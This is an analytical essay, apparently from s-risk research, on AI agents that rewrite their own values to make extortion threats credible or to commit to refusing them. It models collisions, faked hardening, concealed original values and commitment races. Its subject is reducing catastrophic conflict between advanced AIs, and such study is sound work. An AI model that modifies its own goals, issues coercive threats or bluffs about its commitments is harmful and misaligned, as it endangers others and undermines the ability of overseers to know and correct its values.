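# When extorters and their targets both rewrite their values to commit

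## The question and the skeptical argument

In extortion, one agent threatens to harm another unless it gets what it demands. Whether the threat works depends heavily on what each side believes the other will do. The extorter has to convince its target that it would carry out the threat, and an agent that fears extortion wants to convince everyone that it would never give in. People and states have only rough ways to prove such things, but an advanced AI system might be able to prove them more thoroughly by changing what it wants and letting others see the result. An extorter could make itself want to carry out every threat it makes, and a potential victim could make itself want never to give in. The outcome if both do this matters because a threat that goes wrong between very powerful agents could cause suffering on an unprecedented scale.

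Suppose that two agents have $10,000 each and care only about their own money. One of them, the extorter, has a button that destroys all of the other's money and costs $500 to press. Before they meet, the extorter reasons that nobody will believe it would waste $500 on destruction. So it rewrites its values to want to press the button whenever someone refuses its demand, more than it wants to keep the $500. The other agent, the target, reasons that anyone known to pay will face demands, so it rewrites its values to prefer losing everything to paying anything under threat. Neither knows what the other has done. When they meet, the extorter demands $1,000, the target refuses, and the extorter presses the button. The dollar figures come from Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios*.

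The extorter is now $500 poorer and the target has lost $10,000. Both would have done better if the extorter had made no demand or if the target had paid. This outcome required both changes of values. If only the extorter had changed, the target would have paid $1,000 to save $10,000. If only the target had changed, the extorter would have gained nothing by making a demand and would not have wanted to spend $500 to punish a refusal. If neither had changed, the target could have refused because the threat would have been a bluff.

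### Threats, commitments and values

A threat is a conditional pledge to do harm. Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), group threats with promises as "conditional strategic moves", which can either stop someone from acting (deterrence) or make someone act (compellence). Extortion is a form of compellence. Baumann defines it as threatening to leave another agent worse off than it would be by default unless the extorter receives resources such as money or time. Trade, by contrast, makes both sides better off than the default. Retaliation also does harm, but in response to something harmful or uncooperative that the other side did.

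That definition depends on the word "default", which Baumann concedes is vague. It could mean whatever an agent would have done if it were just maximizing its own utility. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it, and an agent maximizes utility when it picks the action with the highest number on average, given what it believes. This meaning works poorly for agents that rewrite their values, because the extorter in the story is maximizing its rewritten utility function when it presses the button, so pressing it would count as default behavior. The definition needs a fixed standard, and the natural one is the agent's original values, meaning what it wanted before it changed anything. The agent also uses these values to decide whether a change is worth making.

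A threat is credible if the target has good reason to believe that the extorter would carry it out. The $500 button shows why this is hard to achieve. Once the target has refused, pressing the button gains the extorter nothing, so an extorter that cares only about money will not press it, and a target that understands this will not pay. A commitment is anything that removes the option of backing down or makes it unattractive. Slantchev lists three ways to make one: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. Rewriting one's values is closest to changing payoffs, except that it changes only how the agent values outcomes, not the outcomes themselves. In this report, hardening means changing one's own values so that one wants to carry out threats (for an extorter) or refuse them (for a target). A collision occurs when a hardened extorter threatens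 a hardened target. An executed threat is one that the target refuses and the extorter then carries out.

Extortion could be catastrophic because a powerful agent could threaten harm on a very large scale. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of an outcome with severe suffering in astronomical amounts, far more than the Earth has seen in its history. If a target cares about the welfare of others, the most effective threat against it may be a threat to create suffering. Baumann therefore counts agents that threaten others among the sources of s-risk.

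### Why an agent would rewrite its values at all

Changing one's own goals is a bad idea for most purposes. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls the tendency to protect them "goal-content integrity". An agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a chess robot that resists being made to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument and found that the ability to modify oneself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of a modification and judges the future by its current utility function. Not all learning systems meet both conditions. According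 to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), model-free agents, which learn what actions bring reward without building a model of the world, do not judge future scenarios by their current utility function, and some other standard learning methods do not predict how a self-modification would affect later behavior. Either sort of agent might drift into new values by accident, whereas hardening is deliberate.

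Strategic interaction has been a recognized exception to the rule for about as long as the rule has been discussed. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, describes an agent that adds a term to its utility function favoring revenge, even when revenge sets back its other goals. An opponent may decide not to attack if it can be sure that the term is there, but Omohundro adds that the agent's disclosure has to be believable. Bostrom's list of exceptions includes social signaling: an agent that keeps missing out on deals because nobody trusts it might make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. His remaining exceptions are cases where others have preferences about the agent's goals, where the agent itself has such preferences, or where part of a utility function takes more resources to store than it is worth. Omohundro's later essay adds changes made under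 duress, as when a defeated military system accepts partly altered goals to avoid destruction.

These cases are consistent with the reasoning behind goal-content integrity, because the agent still evaluates the change by its current values. It expects other agents to treat it better afterwards, by enough to outweigh the loss from later acting on slightly different values. Omohundro's example is defensive and Bostrom's is cooperative, but an extorter can add a term for carrying out threats as easily as a defender can add one for revenge.

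### The skeptical argument

There is a natural reply to the story of the button, which is that agents clever enough to rewrite their values would be too clever to end up there. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Carrying out a refused threat costs the extorter something and gains it nothing.
2. A capable target can make itself unwilling to yield.
3. A capable extorter can see that the target has done so.
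4. So threatening such a target does not pay, and extorters will not do it.
5. So executed threats will be rare, and so will the suffering they cause.

This is a reconstruction. No single author seems to have defended all five steps as one argument, though several hold parts of it.

Baumann comes closest to the chain from premise 2 to premise 4, but rejects it. In the rejected argument, two agents can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly, so the extorter correctly predicts that the target will not give in, sees nothing to gain and refrains. Baumann's essay still gives some independent support for premise 2. Targets have every reason to prepare long before a threat arrives, and some already do. The United States, for example, has a public policy of never giving in to terrorists' ransom demands, which gives the government an added reason not to pay, because paying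 would damage its credibility. And since extortion destroys value overall, an agent that does not know whether it will end up as extorter or target should on average want threats to be less feasible. This support is weakened by the fact that each agent would prefer someone else to do the work of making threats less feasible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory, offer a more philosophical defense of refusing. Roughly, the theory is that an agent should choose as if it were deciding what its decision procedure does everywhere that procedure operates, including inside other agents' predictions of it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a case where someone can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. Under the theory, the person should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane.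 "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes, since the blackmail has already happened.

That dispute is about whether an agent with ordinary values should refuse, so a hardened target can avoid it. By the time the demand arrives, the target wants to refuse, whichever decision theory it follows. But a version of Schwarz's complaint still applies, because if the threat comes anyway, the outcome is bad by the target's original values. Premise 2 is therefore fairly safe as a claim about what targets could do, but whether they would be wise to do it depends on how extorters respond.

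Some people are sympathetic to this conclusion. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, an overview from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with s-risks, credits Allan Dafoe with coining the "Super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". This is the hypothesis that sufficiently advanced artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be extremely capable at cooperating with other advanced AI. The overview does not say that Dafoe believes it. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), expects that smart agents will likely avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but considers the usual arguments for this overconfident. One of DiGiovanni's own reasons is that aggressive demands are riskier than fair ones, because a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand. That would make collisions uncommon but not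 impossible.

### The objection

The objection is that the extorter can rewrite its values too. A target might bind itself to refuse and expect extorters to adjust, but an extorter can likewise bind itself to punish refusal and expect targets to adjust. Baumann drops the tempting answer because it seems just as plausible that the extorter verifiably commits to following through and the target, predicting this, gives in. Baumann sees no obvious solution even when both sides can predict each other perfectly. DiGiovanni makes the same point about an agent that refuses high demands and trusts others to moderate theirs, writing that this reasoning "can just be turned on its head" by an agent committed to a high demand.

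The idea is older than these essays. In the forum exchange *What's to stop the Countess from having precommitted to never respond to blackmail?*, a baron blackmails a countess. One participant observes that a baron who can commit to some act unless he is paid never has to perform it, so it does not matter how much the act would hurt him. Another replies that the countess can just decide not to pay, unconditionally. Each is right about one side, but if both sides commit, the baron has to perform the act.

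Neither party needs to think of itself as an extorter. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The Commitment Races problem*, imagines two AGIs that think about game theory for a little while and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them, but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. "Bullying" is vague in the same way as "default", and here both agents have committed to acting on their own interpretation.

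Premise 1 of the skeptical argument stays true by the extorter's original values, since the $500 is gone either way. But it no longer predicts what the extorter will do, because after hardening the extorter would rather press the button than keep the money. It also matters which values we use to judge the outcome. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) defines costly conflict as an outcome to which all the agents involved prefer some other outcome. The collision in the story clearly qualifies by the original values, but the hardened extorter would not want to stand down.

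The objection relies on premise 2. If agents cannot rewrite their values in a way that others believe, the target cannot protect itself by hardening, and the extorter's hardening will not frighten anyone. A skeptic who answered the objection by denying that extorters can harden would have to explain why targets still can.

Premise 3 also holds as a claim about what an extorter could find out, but it leaves open when the extorter looks. An inspecting extorter, one that checks the target's values before deciding whether to threaten, has no reason to threaten a target that is sure to refuse. This is true even if the extorter has hardened, because wanting to carry out the threats one has made is no reason to make a hopeless one. Premise 4 therefore holds for an inspecting extorter, but it fails for a blind extorter, which commits itself to a threat without knowing the target's values, as the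 one in the story did. An extorter may have a reason to stay blind, since, as DiGiovanni points out, an agent that waits to learn the other's demand before making its own gives up the chance to influence that demand. Each side may then gain by binding itself before it learns how the other is bound, which Kokotajlo calls a commitment race.

Premise 5 could still be true if premise 4 were false. Suppose extorters harden and most targets, seeing this, give in. Extortion would then be common, but very few threats would be carried out, so the skeptic would be wrong about how agents behave but right about the suffering. The skeptic's forecast about suffering would be wrong only if collisions happened often enough or did enough harm.

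## Describing each change of values as a change in payoffs

### The four combinations

To keep the numbers in the button story small, let one unit stand for $100. If the target yields, it gives the extorter 10 units. If the extorter carries out its threat, it loses 5 and the target loses 100. If the extorter makes no threat, or drops its threat after the target refuses, both get 0. These payoffs reflect the agents' original values.

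With those values the threat is empty, as it was in the story. If the target refuses, the extorter would rather drop the threat and stay at 0 than carry it out and end up at −5, so the target can refuse and lose nothing.

The simplest way to represent hardening in the example is as a penalty that an agent subtracts from its own score when it does what it wants to stop itself from doing. The extorter subtracts a penalty whenever it fails to execute a threat after a target refuses. Any penalty above 5 is enough. With a penalty of 6, dropping the threat scores −6 and executing it scores −5, so the extorter executes. The target subtracts a penalty whenever it yields to a threat. If execution is certain, refusing scores −100 and yielding scores −10 before the penalty, so the penalty has to be above 90. With a penalty of 91, yielding scores −101, so the target refuses.

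The penalty on paying must exceed 90 if the target is certain that the extorter will carry out the threat. If the target thinks the chance is only 50%, it loses 50 on average by refusing, and a penalty just above 40 is enough. Below a 10% chance it needs no penalty, because it already expects to lose less by refusing than by paying. So an extorter facing a target that still has its original values only has to convince it that the chance is above 10%.

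Here are the results, with the extorter's payoff first and everything scored by original values:

| | Target keeps its original values | Target wants to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Extorter keeps its original values** | 0, 0 (empty threat) | 0, 0 (empty threat) |
| **Extorter wants to execute threats it has made** | 10, −10 (target yields) | −5, −100 if it makes a threat; 0, 0 if it does not |

Neither agent ever incurs its penalty, because a hardened extorter does not drop threats and a hardened target does not yield. The penalties affect the outcome only by ruling those choices out. In a collision, each agent does the best it can by its new values, because −5 is better than −6 and −100 is better than −101. By their original values, they have lost 105 units between them.

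Hardening is riskier for the target than for the extorter. An extorter that hardens gains 10 if the target yields and loses 5 if it has to carry out its threat. A target that hardens against a hardened extorter saves 10 if this deters the extorter and loses an extra 90 if it doesn't.

### Wanting to execute threats and wanting to make them

The bottom-right cell of the table has two results because an extorter can want to carry out its threats without wanting to make them. An inspecting extorter that has only the penalty for dropping a refused threat leaves a hardened target alone, because a threat would end at −5 and the penalty applies only after a threat. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* describes agents that care only about consequences as bullies who threaten someone only insofar as the victim might give in, and this extorter still chooses its victims that way.

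An extorter could also make itself want to threaten, whoever the target is. Give it a further penalty of 6 for letting any target go without a threat. Leaving the hardened target alone now counts as −6, while a threat that ends in execution counts as −5. The extorter therefore threatens an agent that it knows will refuse, and then executes. Each side can see the other's values perfectly and they still collide. A blind extorter may collide with a target by mistake, but an extorter that wants to make threats needs no mistake. (Wanting to make threats has little effect without wanting to execute them. The extorter makes its demand, the target refuses, the extorter gives up, and both stay at 0.)

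These two desires are easy to confuse. Suppose that the extorter gives itself a reward of 6 for executing a refused threat, instead of a penalty of 6 for dropping it. It still executes the threat after a refusal, since executing now counts as −5 + 6 = 1 and dropping counts as 0. But it now also expects 1 from threatening a hardened target and 0 from leaving it alone, so it makes the threat. It would still prefer the payment, which is worth 10, but with a reward above 15 it would prefer a refusal. Omohundro's term for revenge, meant to "encourage" revenge even at a loss, sounds more like a reward than a penalty. An agent that confused the two could end up seeking conflicts when it had only meant to be prepared for them.

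A general liking for harm would be worse still. Pinker (1997), in *How the Mind Works*, calls a threat boring if the threatener would want to carry it out anyway, as when a homeowner tells a burglar that she will call the police. Boring threats are credible without any commitment, so an extorter might want to make its own threat boring. But if it gained 6 from harming the target whether or not the target had paid, it would carry out the threat even after payment, because 10 − 5 + 6 = 11 is better than 10. The target would then lose 110 by paying and 100 by refusing, so it would refuse, and the extorter would carry out the threat. Leaving out the 6 that the extorter gains from the harm, the result is −5 for the extorter and −100 for the target, the same as in a collision, although the target has not hardened.

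Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, found the same difficulty in a model where the threatener cannot commit to carrying out the threat after a refusal or to holding back after a payment. If carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off, the threat extracts nothing. If it would leave the threatener better off and the game has a last round, the victim pays nothing and the threatener carries out the threat. The threatener would do so in the last round even if paid, so the victim would not pay then. With no later payment to wait for, the threatener would carry out the threat in the round before too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The victim can keep itself safe only if the game has no fixed end, by making a stream of payments, because the threatener then holds back in expectation of the next one. A one-time demand therefore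 needs a more precise change of values, one that makes the extorter want to do harm if and only if the target refuses.

By its original values, an extorter loses 5 each time it threatens a target that has already hardened. Wanting to make such threats could benefit the extorter only if it discouraged targets from hardening in the first place, which depends on who commits first and what the other side can see.

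### When an agent would make the change

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an AGI would want to change its utility function:

1. It expects to do better by its old utility function if it makes the change.
2. It cares about how other agents will interact with it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

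They think the first condition is probably necessary and sufficient by itself, but that it will usually hold only when the other two do.

An agent can meet that first condition because, as Miller and colleagues argue, changing one's values can be part of the best way of acting by the old ones when others respond to the values themselves. If others responded only to actions, the agent could do just as well by keeping its old values and choosing the same actions. Their example is a villain who has a scanner that reads utility functions and will shoot anyone who does not adopt the one he demands. The extorter is in a less dramatic version of the scanned person's position, since its target responds to what the extorter will want to do after a refusal.

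The second condition limits where hardening makes sense. An AGI that quickly became the most powerful agent would probably have no reason to change its values, because it would not need to worry about how others treat it. With a few powerful peers, it would probably make some changes. Miller and colleagues think that in a very competitive environment, where doing slightly worse than one's peers means not surviving, an AGI might under certain conditions replace almost all of its original utility function with one that influences others well. Collisions are therefore more of a problem in worlds with several powerful agents than in a world that one agent dominates.

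Reputation could partly substitute for hardening. An extorter that expects many future targets might execute a threat at a loss so that the next target believes it. But Miller and colleagues point out that the ability to rewrite one's values also weakens reputation. An agent that has publicly broken its word can modify itself so that others believe it again, so it has less to lose by breaking its word, and others will trust its reputation less. Others can also learn something from an agent's choice not to modify itself. Miller and colleagues compare self-modification to a spell that everyone knows would force the caster to tell the truth. If people could cast it before a first date or a criminal trial, anyone who declined would look dishonest. Similarly, an extorter that could visibly harden but hasn't gives its target a reason to call its bluff.

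Miller and colleagues describe how each side of blackmail could change itself. A blackmailer can publicly modify itself so that others believe its threats. A potential victim can publicly give itself a large loss of utility from giving in, and they expect that blackmailers who know about this would likely leave it alone, even if the victim finds their threats credible. That expectation fits an extorter that only wants to carry out the threats it has made and can see what kind of target it faces, but not one that wants to make threats regardless. Miller and colleagues consider each side separately and do not discuss the case where both have changed.

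In their negotiation example, two agents have to split $100, and if they cannot agree, neither gets anything. An agent that would lose an enormous amount of utility from getting less than $80 will probably get its $80, because the other agent prefers $20 to nothing. If both agents have this utility function, they both get nothing. By its original values, each has given up about $50, which it could have had from an even split. This is milder than a collision in the running example, since a failed negotiation leaves both agents where they started, while an executed threat leaves the target 100 units below that. Both failures happen because each change of values helps against an agent that has not made it but backfires against one that has.

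It is harder to say how often two such agents would meet. Miller and colleagues think we should be very uncertain about how an AGI would modify itself for negotiations, since we don't know what negotiations it will expect or what it will learn about negotiating. In their January 2020 draft, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, they also consider a population of agents whose utility functions are either "Aggressive" or "Passive". An Aggressive agent does best against a Passive one, because it gets its way in disputes. The worst outcome occurs when two Aggressive agents meet, because they spend considerable resources fighting. In equilibrium, the population has some agents of each type, so Aggressive agents keep fighting each other even though nobody gains from it.

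### Emotions as guarantors of threats

Economists had the idea that having certain desires can make a threat credible long before anyone applied it to AI. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, trace it to Thomas Schelling, whose analysis of commitment explains how a house seller in an uncontrollable rage might get a better price than a calm one. Later writers turned this into a theory of what emotions are for. Jack Hirshleifer stated the thesis in the title of an essay, *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, built a model in which people's tastes depend on how well those tastes help them commit to actions that will later seem unattractive. Frank's example is blushing, which may embarrass a liar at the time but makes known blushers easier to trust.

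Frank's example is about trust, while Friedman and Singh's *Equilibrium Vengeance* (2002) analyzes a desire to do harm. Much like the running example, it separates a player's utility, which determines what the player does, from its fitness, or material payoff, which measures how well the player has done. In the game, one player can stay out, which gives both players 0, or trust the other. If the second player cooperates, both get 1. If the second player betrays the first, the betrayer gets 2 and the truster gets −1. When both players are selfish, the first stays out because the second would always betray. Friedman and Singh then let the truster punish a betrayal, but each unit of harm lowers the punisher's own payoff by *c* units. They also give the truster a taste for vengeance of strength *v*, which adds to its utility when it does harm but adds nothing to its fitness.

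A truster with this taste does *v*/*c* units of harm and loses *v* of its own payoff. The betrayer is left with 2 − *v*/*c*, which is less than the 1 it would get by cooperating exactly when *v* is greater than *c*. Vengefulness therefore deters betrayal only above that threshold, where the second player cooperates and both get 1. The extorter's penalty has a similar threshold at 5, so with a penalty of 4 it would still drop its threats. In Friedman and Singh's model, a more vengeful player does more harm and loses more whenever someone defects by mistake, so being more vengeful than necessary is a disadvantage. In the running example, nothing keeps the penalty small, because an extorter with a penalty of 6,000 acts exactly like one with a penalty of 6.

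*What to Maximize if You Must*, by Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, showed more generally that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions of a player's payoffs, some degree of distortion benefits the player through its effect on the opponents. This suggests that such changes of values are not unusual. But even if each player benefits from distorting its own payoffs, they may not both be better off when both do it, as the eighty-percent negotiators found.

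Reed and DeScioli also tested whether displays of anger make threats more believable. Participants played an online ultimatum game for one dollar, in which a proposer offers a split and a responder either accepts it or destroys the whole sum. Before the offer, the responder sent a written demand and a short video of her face. She was actually an actress working for the experimenters, and her expression was either angry or neutral. When she demanded 70% of the money, which is hard to believe because refusing a lower offer would leave her with nothing, proposers offered more on average if she looked angry. When she demanded 50%, which was believable anyway, her expression made no difference. This supports the idea that anger adds credibility, since an angry face that merely frightened or upset people should have raised offers in both cases. *Credible Threats* (2025) develops a similar theory,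 in which threats influence behavior through beliefs and emotions and can have dramatic effects where standard analysis predicts none.

People cannot choose their emotions very freely, though. Kokotajlo's example is Inigo Montoya, the character in *The Princess Bride* who devotes his life to avenging his father. Even he could not have made that commitment on a whim, without the murder. An AGI could just alter its code. But others can read a person's anger on their face, whereas the AGI would need some other way to show what it had done.

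In most of this work, only one side commits itself. The vengeful player in Friedman and Singh's game faces an ordinary selfish opponent, and the proposers in the experiment could not bind themselves to a low offer. Pinker, however, considers commitment by both sides. He lists defenses against threats, such as a sticker on a delivery truck saying that the driver does not know the combination to the safe, and warns that expensive threats can lead to a "cycle of self-incapacitation". In his example, protesters lie down on the railroad tracks that lead to a planned nuclear power plant, and a reasonable engineer has to stop the train. The railroad company then tells the engineer to set the throttle so that the train moves. Each side gains by giving up its ability to back down, as long as the other side can still back down.

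### Deciding what counts as a threat

A penalty needs a trigger. The extorter's trigger is fairly simple because it knows what it has demanded, though it still has to decide whether a late payment, or 9 units instead of 10, counts as a refusal. The target's is harder to specify, because its values have to define "threat" in a way that covers demands nobody has thought of yet. Miller and colleagues ask how a negotiator who insists on $80 out of $100 differs from one who reasonably asks for $50, or from a barista who withholds a café latte unless the customer pays $3.95. They add that an AGI might want to refuse all blackmail but still be willing to bribe some of its enemies to become its allies, which makes the definition even harder to write.

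If the definition is too narrow, extorters will work around it. Suppose the target's penalty of 91 applies only when someone explicitly says that harm will follow a refusal. A racketeer can then offer the target insurance against accidents for 10 units. The target sees what will happen if it declines, but the penalty does not apply, so it pays as though it had never hardened.

If the definition is too broad, the target will suffer losses that no extorter caused. Suppose a supplier has been giving the target something worth 100 units for free, which lowers its own payoff by 5, and now asks for 10 units to continue. If the baseline is what the target has been getting, this is a demand for 10 backed by a loss of 100, as in the running example. If the baseline is what the target would have without the supplier, it is an offer to sell something worth 100 for 10. A target that uses the first baseline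 refuses and loses the 100. The supplier need not have changed its values, because it gains 5 by stopping.

Perhaps the target could ask whether the other agent would want to carry out the harm under its original values. The extorter loses 5 by executing and the supplier gains 5 by stopping, so the target would judge both cases correctly. But the target would need to know what the other agent wanted before it changed its values, which an extorter would have reason to hide. The target would also wrongly excuse any extorter that profited from doing the harm.

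Two agents can also disagree about whether a demand is a threat. This is harmless if the agent making the demand has the stricter standard, because it will not ask for anything that the other would call extortion. It is dangerous if the agent making the demand sincerely thinks it is fair and has bound itself to punish refusal, while the other has bound itself to refuse because it counts the same demand as a threat.

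### A fight that neither side meant to start

The two AGIs in Kokotajlo's essay are in this position. Both modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies, but they disagree about what counts as bullying. One might count any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions are standard ways of dividing the gains from a deal. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the best deal that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

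Kokotajlo gives no numbers, so the ones in this example are made up. Two agents, A and B, each get 0 if they make no deal. The best available deals lie on two straight lines, one from (0, 10) to (8, 6) and the other from (8, 6) to (10, 0), where the first number in each pair is A's gain and the second is B's.

On the first line, B loses half a unit for each unit A gains, and the product of their gains rises along the whole line. It is 45.5 at (7, 6.5) and 48 at (8, 6). On the second line, B loses three units for each unit A gains, and the product falls, reaching 27 at (9, 3). So the Nash solution is (8, 6).

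In the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, both agents get the same fraction of their maximum possible gain. That maximum is 10 for each agent, so the solution is the point on the frontier where both gain the same amount. On the first line, B gets 10 − *x*/2 when A gets *x*, and the two are equal when *x* = 20/3. The solution is therefore about (6.67, 6.67), which gives each agent two-thirds of its maximum.

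If A judges fairness by the Nash solution and B by Kalai-Smorodinsky, A asks for 8 and B asks for 6.67. By A's standard, B asks for 0.67 too much, and by B's standard, A asks for 1.33 too much. They can't both get what they ask for, because giving A 8 leaves only 6 for B. Each wanted only to avoid being bullied, but has bound itself to refuse unfair terms, as a hardened target would, and to punish whoever insists on them, as a hardened extorter would. So they fight over a difference of less than 1.5 units.

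If the agents swap standards, they no longer fight. A, now using Kalai-Smorodinsky, asks for 6.67, and B, now using Nash, asks for 6. Both demands can be met, with a little left over to divide. Different standards lead to war here only if each agent holds the one that favors it. An agent that binds itself years before it knows whom it will face, as Kokotajlo's AGIs do, cannot tell whether that will happen. If agents tend to find the standard that favors them more convincing, it will happen more often than chance would suggest.

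Two agents could also easily overlook the disagreement in advance. Whenever the available deals look the same from both sides, as when two agents who care only about money split $100, both solutions recommend equal shares. The agents could compare their standards on many such cases and find no difference.

Unlike the original story, this kind of conflict gets around the skeptical argument. Premise 4, that extorters will not threaten a target that is sure to refuse, applies only to agents that know they are making a threat. A and B do not think they are making threats, because each is asking for exactly what is fair by its own standard, so neither has the extorter's reason to withhold its demand.

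## Who commits first and who can see it

Agents A and B fight both because they disagree about fairness and because each commits long before it learns what the other has done. Timing matters just as much in the button story. With the same payoffs, the extorter and the target can end up with no threat, a payment or a collision, depending on who commits first and what the other side can see then.

### Four ways the meeting can go

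Suppose the target hardens first, and the extorter looks at the target's values before deciding whether to threaten it. An extorter that wants only to carry out the threats it has already made will leave this target alone, which saves the target the 10 units it would otherwise have paid.

Now suppose the extorter moves first. It hardens, makes its demand and shows the target its new values while the target still has its original ones. The target pays. It could still harden after hearing the demand, but by its original values that would leave it 90 units worse off. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, makes the same point about timing. Someone who wants to seem too stubborn to threaten has to do so before the other side commits to the threat, and being "incredulous, or out of town" is no use once the messenger arrives. The target has to harden before the extorter binds itself to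 this particular threat. An extorter that has hardened but hasn't yet threatened anyone can still walk away without losing anything.

If neither agent can see the other, both may commit. Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer absolutely binding. When a buyer and a seller meet in person, whoever says the words first wins, because the other can only take the offer or leave it. But if they bargain by letter, and the words bind as soon as the writer signs, each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and they lose a sale both wanted. In the running example, the extorter binds itself to threaten and the target binds itself to refuse, so they collide. Schelling describes commitment as leaving the other side the last clear chance to avoid the damage, an idea he takes from accident law. In a collision, each side wrongly thinks the other still has that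 chance.

In the remaining case, the extorter sees that the target has apparently hardened but suspects a bluff. Let *q* be the probability the extorter assigns to the target yielding. A hardened extorter that makes the threat gains 10 with probability *q* and loses 5 otherwise, so it expects 10*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 15*q* − 5, which is positive when *q* is above 1/3. At *q* = 0.4, the extorter expects to gain 1 unit and makes the threat. If the target wasn't bluffing, they collide.

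So the target has to convince the extorter that its hardening is at least two-thirds likely to be genuine. The extorter's task is much easier, because an unhardened target will pay if it sees more than a 10% chance that the threat will be executed. The gap widens when the extorter loses less by executing a threat. If it lost 1 unit by pressing the button instead of 5, it would threaten whenever *q* was above 1/11, and the target would have to make it about 91% sure that the hardening was genuine.

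Targets also have a reason to fake hardening. If the extorter threatens anyway, a target that only pretended to harden can still pay 10, while one that really hardened loses 100. If extorters could not tell the two apart at all, pretending would always be at least as good as hardening, so appearing to have hardened would prove nothing. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* similarly concludes that, since both sides want to look committed whatever their actual policy, a rational agent should respond only to the strength of the evidence.

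### Hardening that nobody sees

In a single meeting where the extorter can neither see nor predict whether the target has hardened, the extorter's decision to threaten is the same either way. Hardening can then make a difference only after the demand has arrived, when it just removes one of the target's options.

Let *p* be the chance that the extorter would carry out the threat, given everything the target knows when it hears the demand. A hardened target refuses and expects to lose 100*p*. A target with its original values can either refuse or pay 10, so it expects to lose the smaller of 100*p* and 10. Hardening therefore never reduces the target's expected loss. At *p* = 5%, both targets refuse and hardening makes no difference. At 50%, the hardened target expects to lose 40 more than the original would, and at 100% it expects to lose 90 more.

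A target with its original values might still pay a bluffer and lose 10 that a hardened target would have kept, but only if the evidence it had made paying look better than refusing. Even without any deterrent effect, hardening in secret could make sense for an agent that expects to panic or misread the evidence when a threat comes.

The table shows what hardening does for the target in a single meeting, judged by its original values. In the first two rows the extorter has hardened. In the last row it hasn't, and the target knows this.

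| Situation | Target keeps its original values | Target hardens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extorter sees the target's values before committing to a threat | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| Extorter has already committed to a threat | −10 | −100 | −90 |
| Extorter would not carry out its threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hardening protects a target only in the first row, where extorters learn about the hardening before they commit. Predicting it counts as learning about it, so a target that keeps its values private may still benefit if extorters can work out that an agent like it would harden.

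If agents are transparent to one another and extorters are willing to look before they commit, targets should harden early, and premise 4 of the skeptical argument holds. If agents are opaque to one another, a target has no reason to harden for a single meeting, and one that has hardened anyway risks a collision.

### The commitment race

An extorter might prefer not to learn what its target has committed to. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes agents that care only about consequences as "cowards" as well as bullies, because they give in to any credible commitment they learn about. The essay's standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, as long as the other still has one. Each driver would like to know more before throwing out the wheel,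 but a driver who waits may find that the other has already done it.

Schelling also noticed that ignorance can help a bargainer who is known to be out of reach, because he won't hear of the other side's commitment and so can't be deterred by it from making his own.

In the running example, suppose the target knows that the extorter will inspect it, and so has an 80% chance of hardening. The extorter then threatens only if it finds that the target has not hardened, so its expected payoff is 0.2 × 10 = 2. If it commits blindly instead, its expected payoff is 15*s* − 5, where *s* is the chance that the target has kept its original values. With *s* still at 0.2, that is −2, which is worse than inspecting. But a target that knows it faces a blind extorter has good reason not to harden, and if this raises *s* above 7/15, or about 47%, the extorter does better by committing blindly. This requires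 the target to learn of the extorter's blindness before it hardens, just as hardening can deter the extorter only if the extorter knows about it.

Both sides therefore want to commit early and make sure that the other notices. Kokotajlo stresses that "first" depends on what each agent had learned about the other when it made its choice, not on clock time. If the target hardens in March and the extorter, unaware of this, commits to its threat in June, they still collide. If the extorter had instead predicted in January that the target would harden, it would have left the target alone. In Kokotajlo's view, adopting an updateless decision theory, under which an agent keeps to the policy that looked best before it learned its circumstances, is like making many such commitments at once.

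The target may find it slightly easier to commit first. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), unconditional commitments by a single agent may be the easiest kind to make, while conditional ones are usually much harder because the agent must bind itself to a more complex pattern of behavior. The target's "never pay" is simpler than the extorter's "do harm if and only if the target refuses". But if the target also has to tell threats from ordinary trade, its commitment is conditional too.

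One objection Kokotajlo considers is that agents this capable would see the danger and choose better commitments. He answers that they will weigh the benefits of thinking longer against the benefits of committing sooner, but that the latter will lead them to commit earlier than would be best for everyone. When they commit, they may therefore be less wise than people are now, at least in some of the ways that matter. He compares this to the centipede game, in which a pot grows as two players pass it back and forth, but each player would rather take the pot than let the other take it on the next turn.

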